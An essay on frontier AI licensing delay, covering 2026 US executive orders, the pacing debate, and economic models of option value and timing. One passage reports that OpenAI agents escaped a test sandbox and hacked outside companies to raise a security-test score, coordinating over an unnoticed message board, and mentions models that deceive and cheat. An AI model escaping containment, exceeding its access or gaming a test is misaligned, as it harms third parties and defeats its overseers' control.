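# Whether licensing delay is a cost or the intended brake on frontier AI

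## What licensing delay is and where the rules stand

Licensing delay is the time a new AI model stays off the market because its developer needs official permission to release it. The debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Under licensing, a developer needs permission before releasing such a model or, in stricter versions, before training or using it. Similarly, a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, and patients have to wait too. For AI, people disagree about whether the delay is a defect of licensing or its purpose. Some want the delay because it gives testers time to look for dangerous abilities and defenders time to repair weak software before attackers get the model. Others consider it a loss because users go without something useful while foreign developers and freely downloadable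 models gain ground.

A hold is any period in which a finished model stays off general release, whether because of a law, an official request or the developer's own choice. Review latency is only the time from the day a developer submits a model to the decision that permits its release. If a company holds a model for months with no regulator involved, the review latency is zero.

Much also depends on what happens if officials do nothing. A licence requirement keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, while a mere power to block lets the model go out unless they act. An understaffed agency therefore causes long delays under a licence requirement but none under a blocking power, though it may then let through some bad releases.

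### The parts of a delay

A review begins before anyone in government sees the model, when the developer prepares a file with its own test results, a description of the safeguards, and a secure way for outsiders to use the model. The file may then wait in a queue because the examiners are busy with another company's model. Nobody learns anything about the model during that wait, so the queue is the hardest part of the review to defend, except for someone who wants frontier AI to advance more slowly and does not mind how.

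Testing comes next. If the testers find a problem, the developer has to fix it and somebody has to check the fix. Officials then decide whether to approve the model. Even if they do, they may allow only staged access, in which the developer releases the model to a small approved group first and to the public later. Hospitals or banks in that group might use the weeks before the public release to find and patch security holes in their own systems with the model's help.

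Suppose a law promises a "30-day review", and the legislators meant the 30 days for testing. The developer finishes training on day 0.

| Step | Days taken | Ends on day |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the file | 10 | 10 |
| Waiting in the queue | 5 | 15 |
| Testing | 30 | 45 |
| Fixing what the testers found | 14 | 59 |
| Deciding | 6 | 65 |
| Staged access | 30 | 95 |

The review latency is 55 days, from submission on day 10 to the decision on day 65. If the law doesn't count the time the developer spends on repairs, the official figure falls to 41 days, but the model isn't released any sooner. With a 30-day review, the public waits 95 days for the model.

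The law may not have caused all 95 days of delay. Without it, a careful developer might have spent 25 days on its own tests and repairs, so the law would have added 70. If the developer gives examiners an almost finished version, they can work at the same time as its own staff, and the added delay may be very small. Any estimate of the delay a review adds depends on a guess about what the company would have done anyway, and that guess is often the weakest part of the calculation.

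### Training, internal use and release

Which activity is delayed matters as much as how long the delay lasts. Requiring a licence for training holds up work before the model exists and delays every later step. Examiners have little to test at that stage, so they must judge plans, security and the model's predicted abilities.

A licence for public release does not restrict internal use, which means the developer's use of its own model before release, including in AI research. A company that waits 90 days for permission to sell a model can use it throughout that time to write code and run experiments for the next one. Such a rule affects customers much more than the developer's research staff. Slowing the research itself requires restricting internal use. One way to do this is a waiting period, a fixed time in which a developer may not use a new model for a stated purpose, such as improving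 its successor.

Some of the danger also arises before release. On September 16, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organizations. They complained that companies had not been open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and asked for more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally". A rule that covers only public release would not address those incidents.

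Developers can release a model in two ways. Most leading American models are hosted, meaning they run on the developer's own computers, so the developer can restrict or withdraw them after launch. The alternative is to publish open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download and run, and which the developer cannot take back. A reviewer can let a hosted model out early and correct a mistake later, but a decision to release open weights is final, which is a reason to take longer over it.

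### From the 2023 proposals to the 2026 order

Licensing entered mainstream American debate on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain capability level and could revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out a fuller scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to make a deployed model safe against misuse, and that models spread quickly once they are out. They wanted safety standards, including risk assessment before deployment and outside scrutiny; registration and reporting, so that governments could see what companies were building; and a means of enforcement, for which licensing was one option. Both proposals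 treated licensing as a way to enforce standards. Delay was a by-product, and neither proposal centred on the idea that it might be valuable in itself.

Washington chose a milder approach. In 2023, the Biden White House obtained voluntary promises from leading developers to test their systems before public release, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing on the later Trump order. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government, but did not require them to wait for a response. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

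By the spring of 2026, the Trump administration was drafting its own review process. Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but called off the ceremony. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump disliked "certain aspects" of the text, and that he reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other technology industry figures. According to The Next Web, the stated worry was that the order could weaken America's lead in AI.

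The abandoned draft set a review period of 90 days, and the order Trump signed on June 2 sets one of up to 30. The Next Web described the 90-day review as mandatory, but the Washington Times (2026) wrote that the draft, like the order, would have invited companies to take part voluntarily. There is therefore much better evidence for the shorter period than for a change from mandatory to voluntary review, and it would be a mistake to cite the episode as the defeat of a licensing plan.

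### What the June order does

The signed text is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses the tests to determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The definition is based only on cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that was dangerous only in biology, for example.

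Under the order's text, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) instead described vetting for up to a month before public release, and other summaries used similar words. Levi and colleagues explain that the government gets access first, then a small group of partners, then the public. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. In the invented timeline above, the approved group gets the model on day 65 and the public gets it on day 95.

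The order also does not require a decision when the 30 days end. Officials neither approve nor refuse the model, and a developer that dislikes their findings may release it anyway. Strictly speaking, the order therefore creates a period of access but no review latency.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, so agencies cannot rely on that section to require licenses. Many accounts treat the clause as a ban, but it does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws.

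Lawyers who advise AI companies doubt that the scheme will feel voluntary. Levi and colleagues warn that a developer that stays out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* goes further, suggesting that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice because a company that declines risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026), in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, see a new dependency for companies that buy AI, since the window could delay their access to new capabilities, which would hurt businesses that compete by adopting early.

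### The unpublished framework and the accord

The agencies' 60 days ran out at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official declared the framework complete by the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through it with a larger group of companies. They did not publish it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The June order classifies the tests and the threshold for coverage but not the framework, so outside observers had expected to read it.

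Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Smaller developers had a more practical complaint, since open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Stan also reported that a coalition from left and right called for publication. The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026). This secrecy matters for any argument about delay because outsiders cannot learn from the framework when the 30 days start, whether repairs pause the count, or how long a trusted partner's head start lasts.

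In September some senators considered a stronger law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have let the government block models, imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws. Under one version, the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). A power to block is still weaker than a licence, because developers can release a model unless the government acts.

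That month the White House produced another voluntary document, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as designed, and promised to work to keep their tools from hacking into other systems. Neither account mentions a review period or any duty to wait. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord and called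 it only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled.

Trump had also suggested a ten-person board to enforce AI safety. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that the president announced the force on October 4. Clayton is the director of national intelligence, and the force's members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Their appointment does not give the force legal power to issue licenses.

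Other governments have gone further in some respects. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, with penalties for breaching them, but does not require a licence before release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before deployment, by agreement with the developers. China requires companies to register public-facing generative AI services with the authorities.

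The United States has no general licence for AI models, so American evidence about delay comes from voluntary arrangements and improvised holds. Examples include the export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 and the government's work with OpenAI before the July launch of GPT-5.6. Such cases can show how long testing and repairs take when a company and the government both pay close attention to one model. They are a poor guide to the queue that might form if every frontier model needed a permit, or to how officials would behave under a statutory deadline.

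## The case for delay as an intended brake

Besides giving testers and defenders time, people who want a slow review expect it to let public institutions catch up with what the technology now does. They also expect that if one rule makes every developer wait, a careful company won't lose its customers to a hasty one. The rule itself provides this relief from competition, but testing, repair and adaptation happen only if somebody does the work during the hold.

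### Time to test, repair and adapt

Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted at length by the blogger thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that AI development used to contain unplanned gaps. Each model took people months to build, and in that time researchers probed the last one, wrote better tests and hardened infrastructure. As AI systems take over more of the research, the gaps shrink. Hammond notes that METR, an independent evaluator, could not measure model autonomy beyond 13 hours. Defenders also had little time to prepare for freely downloadable equivalents of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. Hammond wants developers to restore the gaps deliberately, as "buffers" between each step in capability and the next.

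The strongest support for this argument in 2026 came from an incident at OpenAI. On July 21 the company disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). According to thezvi, OpenAI had been training models for months while they shared what amounted to a message board, and it noticed only after the hack. Serious faults in a model can therefore go undetected for a long time. But OpenAI had those months and still missed the message board, which suggests that time helps only if someone with enough access is looking for the right thing.

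The case for delay rests on defenders having more work to do than attackers. A bank that learns of a hole in its software has to write a patch, check that it breaks nothing and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that the bank missed. If both get a strong new model on the same morning, the attacker is likely to finish first, but giving the bank a head start of some weeks could reverse that. After the Hugging Face breach, Sam Altman similarly said on a podcast that developers may have to slow down to give "enough time for society to harden".

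Legislatures, courts and schools need years to absorb a new technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. A 30-day review of each model does little to help them, because if every model is released 30 days late, new models still arrive as often as before. The slowness of institutions is therefore a much better argument for slowing AI progress than for briefly delaying each release.

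### Why developers want a common rule

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each finished a model that needs two more months of testing. Each can release now or wait. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is A's outcome and the second is B's, and higher is better.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases now** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B waits, developer A does better by releasing (4 points rather than 3). If B releases, A still does better by releasing (1 rather than 0). B faces the same choice, so both release and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had waited. Now suppose the government imposes a fine worth 2 points on any developer that releases early. Releasing alone then brings 2 instead of 4, and releasing together brings −1 instead of 1. Waiting is now better whatever the other developer does, so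 both wait, nobody pays the fine, and each gets 3 points instead of the 1 it got without the rule.

The Axios headline refers to a prisoner's dilemma, which Hammond says American companies feel caught in with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. The dilemma explains how a chief executive can sincerely ask for a law that slows the company down, yet not slow down without one.

Developers could try to make the bargain themselves. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, explored how they might all pause when one discovers a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. On September 3, 2026, the sponsors of state AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the labs to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). But under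 a private bargain, each company still gains by breaking its promise, and competitors who agree to hold back products may violate antitrust law. Hammond's remedy is an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, with a narrow antitrust exemption and a procedure for coordinated delays.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, denies that the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks frontier research has become so dangerous that a laboratory should stop even if it stops alone, and that one laboratory's stopping makes it easier for the others to stop. The table can include this possibility too. If the developer itself loses 2 points from a hasty release because things go wrong, that loss works like the fine, and the developer waits without any rule. But suppose the developer loses half a point and everyone else loses 50. The developer gets 3.5 by releasing alone and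 3 by waiting, so it releases. The argument for a common rule is strongest where most of the harm would fall on outsiders, as seems true of a large cyberattack or an engineered disease.

A rule also applies only to those under its jurisdiction. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that China's foreign ministry called the American talk of slowing down "fearmongering".

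### How much delay its supporters want

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures a day later (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*) and 1,324 in early August (Willison, 2026). The signers warned that AI research might soon be automated and that capabilities could then outrun human understanding and control. They said that society "may need the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

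Support for the letter was broader among company leaders than among their staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and the signers included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Andrew Trask compared an early list of signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The signers also differed on whether a slowdown was necessary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

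Ball later explained that he and most of the signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, during which progress would be "still much faster than even today's rate". On this reading, the letter is about preventing a sudden acceleration, and a person could sign it while wanting AI to improve faster than it does now.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress now. Amodei wanted this because AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer, and because a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face attack had pursued a goal that nobody had set them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among developers in democracies, and then an attempt at global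 coordination. Training would not halt, he wrote, but companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. White reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent evaluators but stressed the need to "accelerate and spread the benefits".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states might build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. The same essay outlines legislation that includes "speed limits" on AI systems improving AI.

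Others want more. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Senator Bernie Sanders asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause outright. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction, complained that the July letter was "softpedaling".

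The letter's signers and Amodei mostly want to control how fast developers build more capable models, and they aren't campaigning for licensing. A release licence doesn't directly control that pace, so anyone who cites the letter in support of a long pre-release review has to show that holding back a release also slows the research behind it.

Critics also distrust the AI companies that call for a pause. Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause AI development, and manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, found it convenient that a company would want its competitors paused while billions of dollars keep coming in. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The suspicion is reasonable, since a freeze tends to favour whoever is ahead when it starts. But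 Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is a recipe for the worst outcomes. He objects to letting the industry set its own pace, which is a reason to give that power to a public body.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists had a general argument for waiting long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much the wilderness is worth. Development destroys the wilderness permanently, while waiting leaves both choices open. They showed that this flexibility has a value of its own, now called option value, even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk.

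In an invented example, planners must decide whether to dam a valley. There is an even chance that the valley is ordinary and the dam would be worth 60, and an even chance that the valley contains something irreplaceable and the dam would lose 40. Building now has an expected value of 10 (half of 60 minus half of 40), which is better than never building. But a year's survey would settle which kind of valley it is, and a year's delay would reduce the value of a good dam only from 60 to 55. If the planners wait, they build only if the valley is ordinary, so the expected value is 27.5 (half of 55), much better than building now.

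The result depends on what the planners learn from the survey and whether a bad dam can be removed. If they wait a year, learn nothing and build anyway, the expected value is half of 55 minus half of 40, or 7.5, which is worse than building at once. If they could build now and remove a bad dam after a year at a total loss of 2, the expected value of building now would be half of 60 minus half of 2, or 29, which is better than waiting. Delay is worthwhile when the harm is hard to undo and waiting reveals something that could change the decision.

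### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply this reasoning to technologies like AI. They model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. No one knows in advance whether the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back to the old technology. The damage grows in proportion to the new technology's power and exceeds its benefits.

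Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming. In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The paper's formula for updating beliefs then gives a probability of about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

A planner acting for society should let a sector switch once

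$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O \;>\; \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output the sector gains today. $Q_O$ and $Q_N$ are the quality of the old and new technologies, and $\alpha$ measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, $\mu$ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, $\lambda$ is the rate at which it would arrive, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket contains what a trapped sector loses, which is all the future output of the old technology plus all future damage $\delta$ in excess of the new technology's benefits. The growth rates of the two technologies are $g_O$ and $g_N$, and $\rho$ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

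As years pass without a disaster, $\mu$ falls and the new technology's advantage grows, so more sectors pass the test, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. In the example, the whole economy takes about 40 years to switch if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

Acemoglu and Lensman reach the odd result that a better technology should spread more slowly, because faster growth also means faster-growing damage and a short delay loses little compared with so rich a future. The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. With a discount rate of 4%, permanent damage that grows at 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times its first-year size. At 3.8% growth, the multiple is 500. They also assume that the two technologies start out equal in quality, so early caution forgoes almost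 nothing. If a frontier model were already much better than the tools it replaces, waiting would sacrifice more from the first day. The 40 and 60 years are therefore no guide to how long a review should last. The published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), is a little more guarded, in that adoption only "typically" follows the accelerating path.

The more durable result is that private firms switch too early, because they count only the part of the damage that they would bear themselves. The developer in the half-point example releases too early for the same reason. Taxes tailored to each sector would correct this. Where those aren't practical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allowing it in the others. That is closer to staged access than to a licence that keeps a model from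 everybody.

### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether many sectors use the technology or none do. They concede that early adoption might speed up the learning or add to the risk. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, built on that point in his reply, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). He finds that if regulators learn about harms only by watching people use AI, faster adoption is generally better, because society discovers the harms sooner and can respond to them.

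Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, distinguishes "lab learning" from learning in the real world. Laboratory tests cannot easily measure how far a model will displace workers, disrupt schools or spread misinformation, so a pause would reveal little about these harms. Reversibility strengthens the case for going ahead, since a government can withdraw the product if it learns that it is harmful. The hard case for Gans is a harm that is irreversible and cannot be detected in the laboratory. Nobody can learn about such a harm safely, so society has to decide how worried it is. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) proposes small experiments that would expose harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

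This reply seems right about jobs and schools but much weaker about hacking and biological weapons. A tester can ask a model to break into a copy of a hospital's network without giving it access to the real one. The harms from hacking and biological weapons are also the hardest to reverse. Gans's argument thus narrows the case for delay to dangers that testers can find before release. It also gives staged access a second purpose, since the approved users may discover problems that no examiner thought to test for.

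### Time to adapt

Preparation can be worthwhile even when nobody expects to learn anything new about the model. If testers already know that it can find flaws in old banking software, the banks still have to fix the software. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* that governments cannot keep a dangerous capability scarce for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. But the capability usually appears in an expensive frontier model some time before it becomes widely available, and society can use this interval, which Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare.

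Jamie Bernardi and colleagues describe the preparation more fully in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They too expect controls on who can build or obtain a capability to weaken as more developers reach it, so they look for ways to reduce the harm a widespread capability does. Society can make harmful uses less likely, block attempts, or limit the consequences of those that succeed. With AI-assisted fraud, for example, police could pursue the organizers, banks could add checks on unusual transfers, and a compensation scheme could repay victims.

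By Toner's argument, a hold only has to last until particular defences are ready; it need not keep a capability from attackers for good. But the defenders must know what is coming. If officials examine a model in secret and tell no bank or hospital what they found, nobody outside the review can adapt, and the hold wastes some of the time available to prepare.

### What will be done in the interval

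Amodei grants that earlier calls for a pause failed because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. In 2023, he writes, models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can now study these behaviors, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

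Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July letter, found its list of purposes "a little vague" and offered his own, which includes better methods for seeing what happens inside a model, a well-funded and experienced industry of independent auditors, detailed outside investigations of individual incidents, stronger controls on AI systems and better defences against biological attack. Most of these would take months or years. Only the incident investigations, and perhaps some of the auditing, could fit into a 30-day review. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by Carlsmith, who also works at Anthropic, treats restraint on capabilities as one of three ingredients of safe development, alongside progress on safety and the evaluation of risk, and without those two, restraint would just postpone the danger.

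Soares doubts that security measures or stronger oversight would help once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. If that is right, a review that ends on a fixed date can't make such a system safe, however much work the reviewers do, and the sensible policy would be not to build it. For models that haven't reached that point, it is easier to name the specific tests to run, faults to repair and companies to warn.

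A regulator could also make the length of the hold depend on the developer's safety evidence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists several options for slowing development, including a requirement that developers produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. thezvi finds this the most interesting of the options, though harder to implement than the others. A developer with good evidence would get through quickly, and one without it would have a reason to gather some. The risk is that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for the strongest models, so that a hold meant to be temporary never ends. Even some signatories of the July letter worry about this. One OpenAI employee, posting as viemccoy, signed it while promising to resist a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates".

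## The case that delay is a cost

Opponents of licensing consider the same weeks of delay a loss. Some of their objections apply to any delay, however well officials manage it. Others apply only when nobody can predict how long the delay will last or what would end it, and a better law could address those.

### Benefits withheld from people nobody sees

People harmed by a product that a regulator approved can complain publicly and sue, but people who went without a helpful product because a regulator delayed it usually never find out. Officials who fear blame therefore tend to wait too long, even if they are honest and competent. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) illustrates this with propranolol, a heart drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three years after Europeans could get it. The paper followed a suggestion by Kevin Hassett, director of the White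 House National Economic Council, that advanced AI models be released only once they were "proven safe", as drugs are.

Delaying an AI model could also harm people without anyone noticing, such as a patient whose illness it would have detected. But users who wait for a new model still have the old one, so a 30-day hold deprives them only of what the new model would have done better in those 30 days. That loss is small if the new model is slightly better at writing emails, but large if it can do something important that no earlier model could.

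Holding back a release also helps people who can't be identified. If testers find a fault and the developer repairs it, nobody can name the hospital that would otherwise have lost its records. That some of the people harmed by delay are also unseen is a reason to estimate the losses on both sides, but it doesn't by itself favour speed. The argument about blame still holds, because officials will hear more about a bad release than about a needless wait. A deadline would limit the damage from that bias, but even a predictable wait would lose the benefits of an earlier release. That loss counts against any delay, in proportion to its length.

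### Bostrom on timing

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He supposed that our supercluster of galaxies contains about 10 trillion stars and that 10 billion people could live around each. On those figures, humanity loses more than 10 trillion possible lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades wastes a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction wastes all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is 10 million years, he concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

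That conclusion gives weight to everyone who might ever live. The choice is harder for someone who cares mainly about people who exist anyway, and not about creating more people. People alive today gain nothing from a safe future that arrives after they die, so on this "person-affecting" view, Bostrom wrote, speed and safety have to be balanced.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the risk of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, against the deaths it might prevent, counting only people alive now. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that a superintelligence that worked as intended could prevent most of those deaths. People now have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy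 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If the only choice is to launch at once or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the threshold would fall to about 33%.

The 97% figure doesn't mean that people should accept such a risk when they could wait for a lower one. Bostrom's next model allows waiting, and the best wait in years is

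$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and $r$ is the rate at which safety work shrinks that chance. The yearly death rate is $m_0$ today (1 in 40) and $m_1$ after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). If the fraction in the brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. Putting some values into the formula gives these waits:

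| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

In the model, a long wait makes sense only when safety work reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If the work barely reduces the risk, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime. If it reduces the risk very fast, a short wait is enough. Even when a long wait makes sense, the risk at launch can remain high. In the case with the 9.4-year wait, the chance of killing everyone is still about 19% on the day of launch.

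Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects it to improve fastest in the first weeks or months after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, a rule based on the results does better than any fixed date, because it releases a system that keeps passing and holds back one that keeps failing.

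Bostrom's paper gives some support to holding back a finished, very powerful system, but much less to slowing the work that leads up to it. He says that the analysis does not by itself imply any policy. A badly run pause could add paperwork without improving safety, push the work into the military or to less careful countries, or harden into a permanent ban. He also notes that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy.

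The mathematician Olle Häggström called the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Leaving out future generations greatly affects the conclusion. Bostrom's own 2003 argument implies that a launch at 19% risk would be wrong if another century of work could lower that risk by even one percentage point.

At 170,000 deaths a day, 5.1 million people die during a 30-day licensing review, but the review is responsible for those deaths only if it makes the cures arrive 30 days later. If the developer keeps using the model for research while officials examine it, the cures may arrive on the same day as they would have without the review.

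### Defenders wait too

The same model can help an attacker find a flaw in a hospital's software and help the hospital find it first. A licensing delay keeps the model from both. This does little harm if attackers have nothing comparable, but if they already have a similar model, perhaps a stolen or freely downloadable one, defenders have weaker tools than attackers until the delay ends.

The worry about delay arose with Anthropic's Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organizations access. Officials apparently feared that the model would reach the wrong hands and that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. Any hospital or bank next in line would have had to keep waiting. Britain had a similar concern after the United States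 restricted foreign access to Fable 5 in June. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the British government began to assess whether even brief delays could leave British companies more exposed to AI-enabled attacks.

Staged access is the obvious answer, and Anthropic had already adopted it. Under Project Glasswing, selected companies used Mythos to find and patch their own weaknesses while the public did not yet have access. Even Lyons, who opposes government vetting, praises this arrangement as responsible self-policing in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026). PBS reported that Anthropic had admitted another 150 organizations by June 2.

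Deciding who gets early access is difficult. Large technology companies and banks are easy to identify and have staff who can use the model. Pethokoukis (2026) describes Vice President Vance's worry about small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities, which have neither advantage. The title of the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expresses a related fear, that early access will make powerful companies even more powerful.

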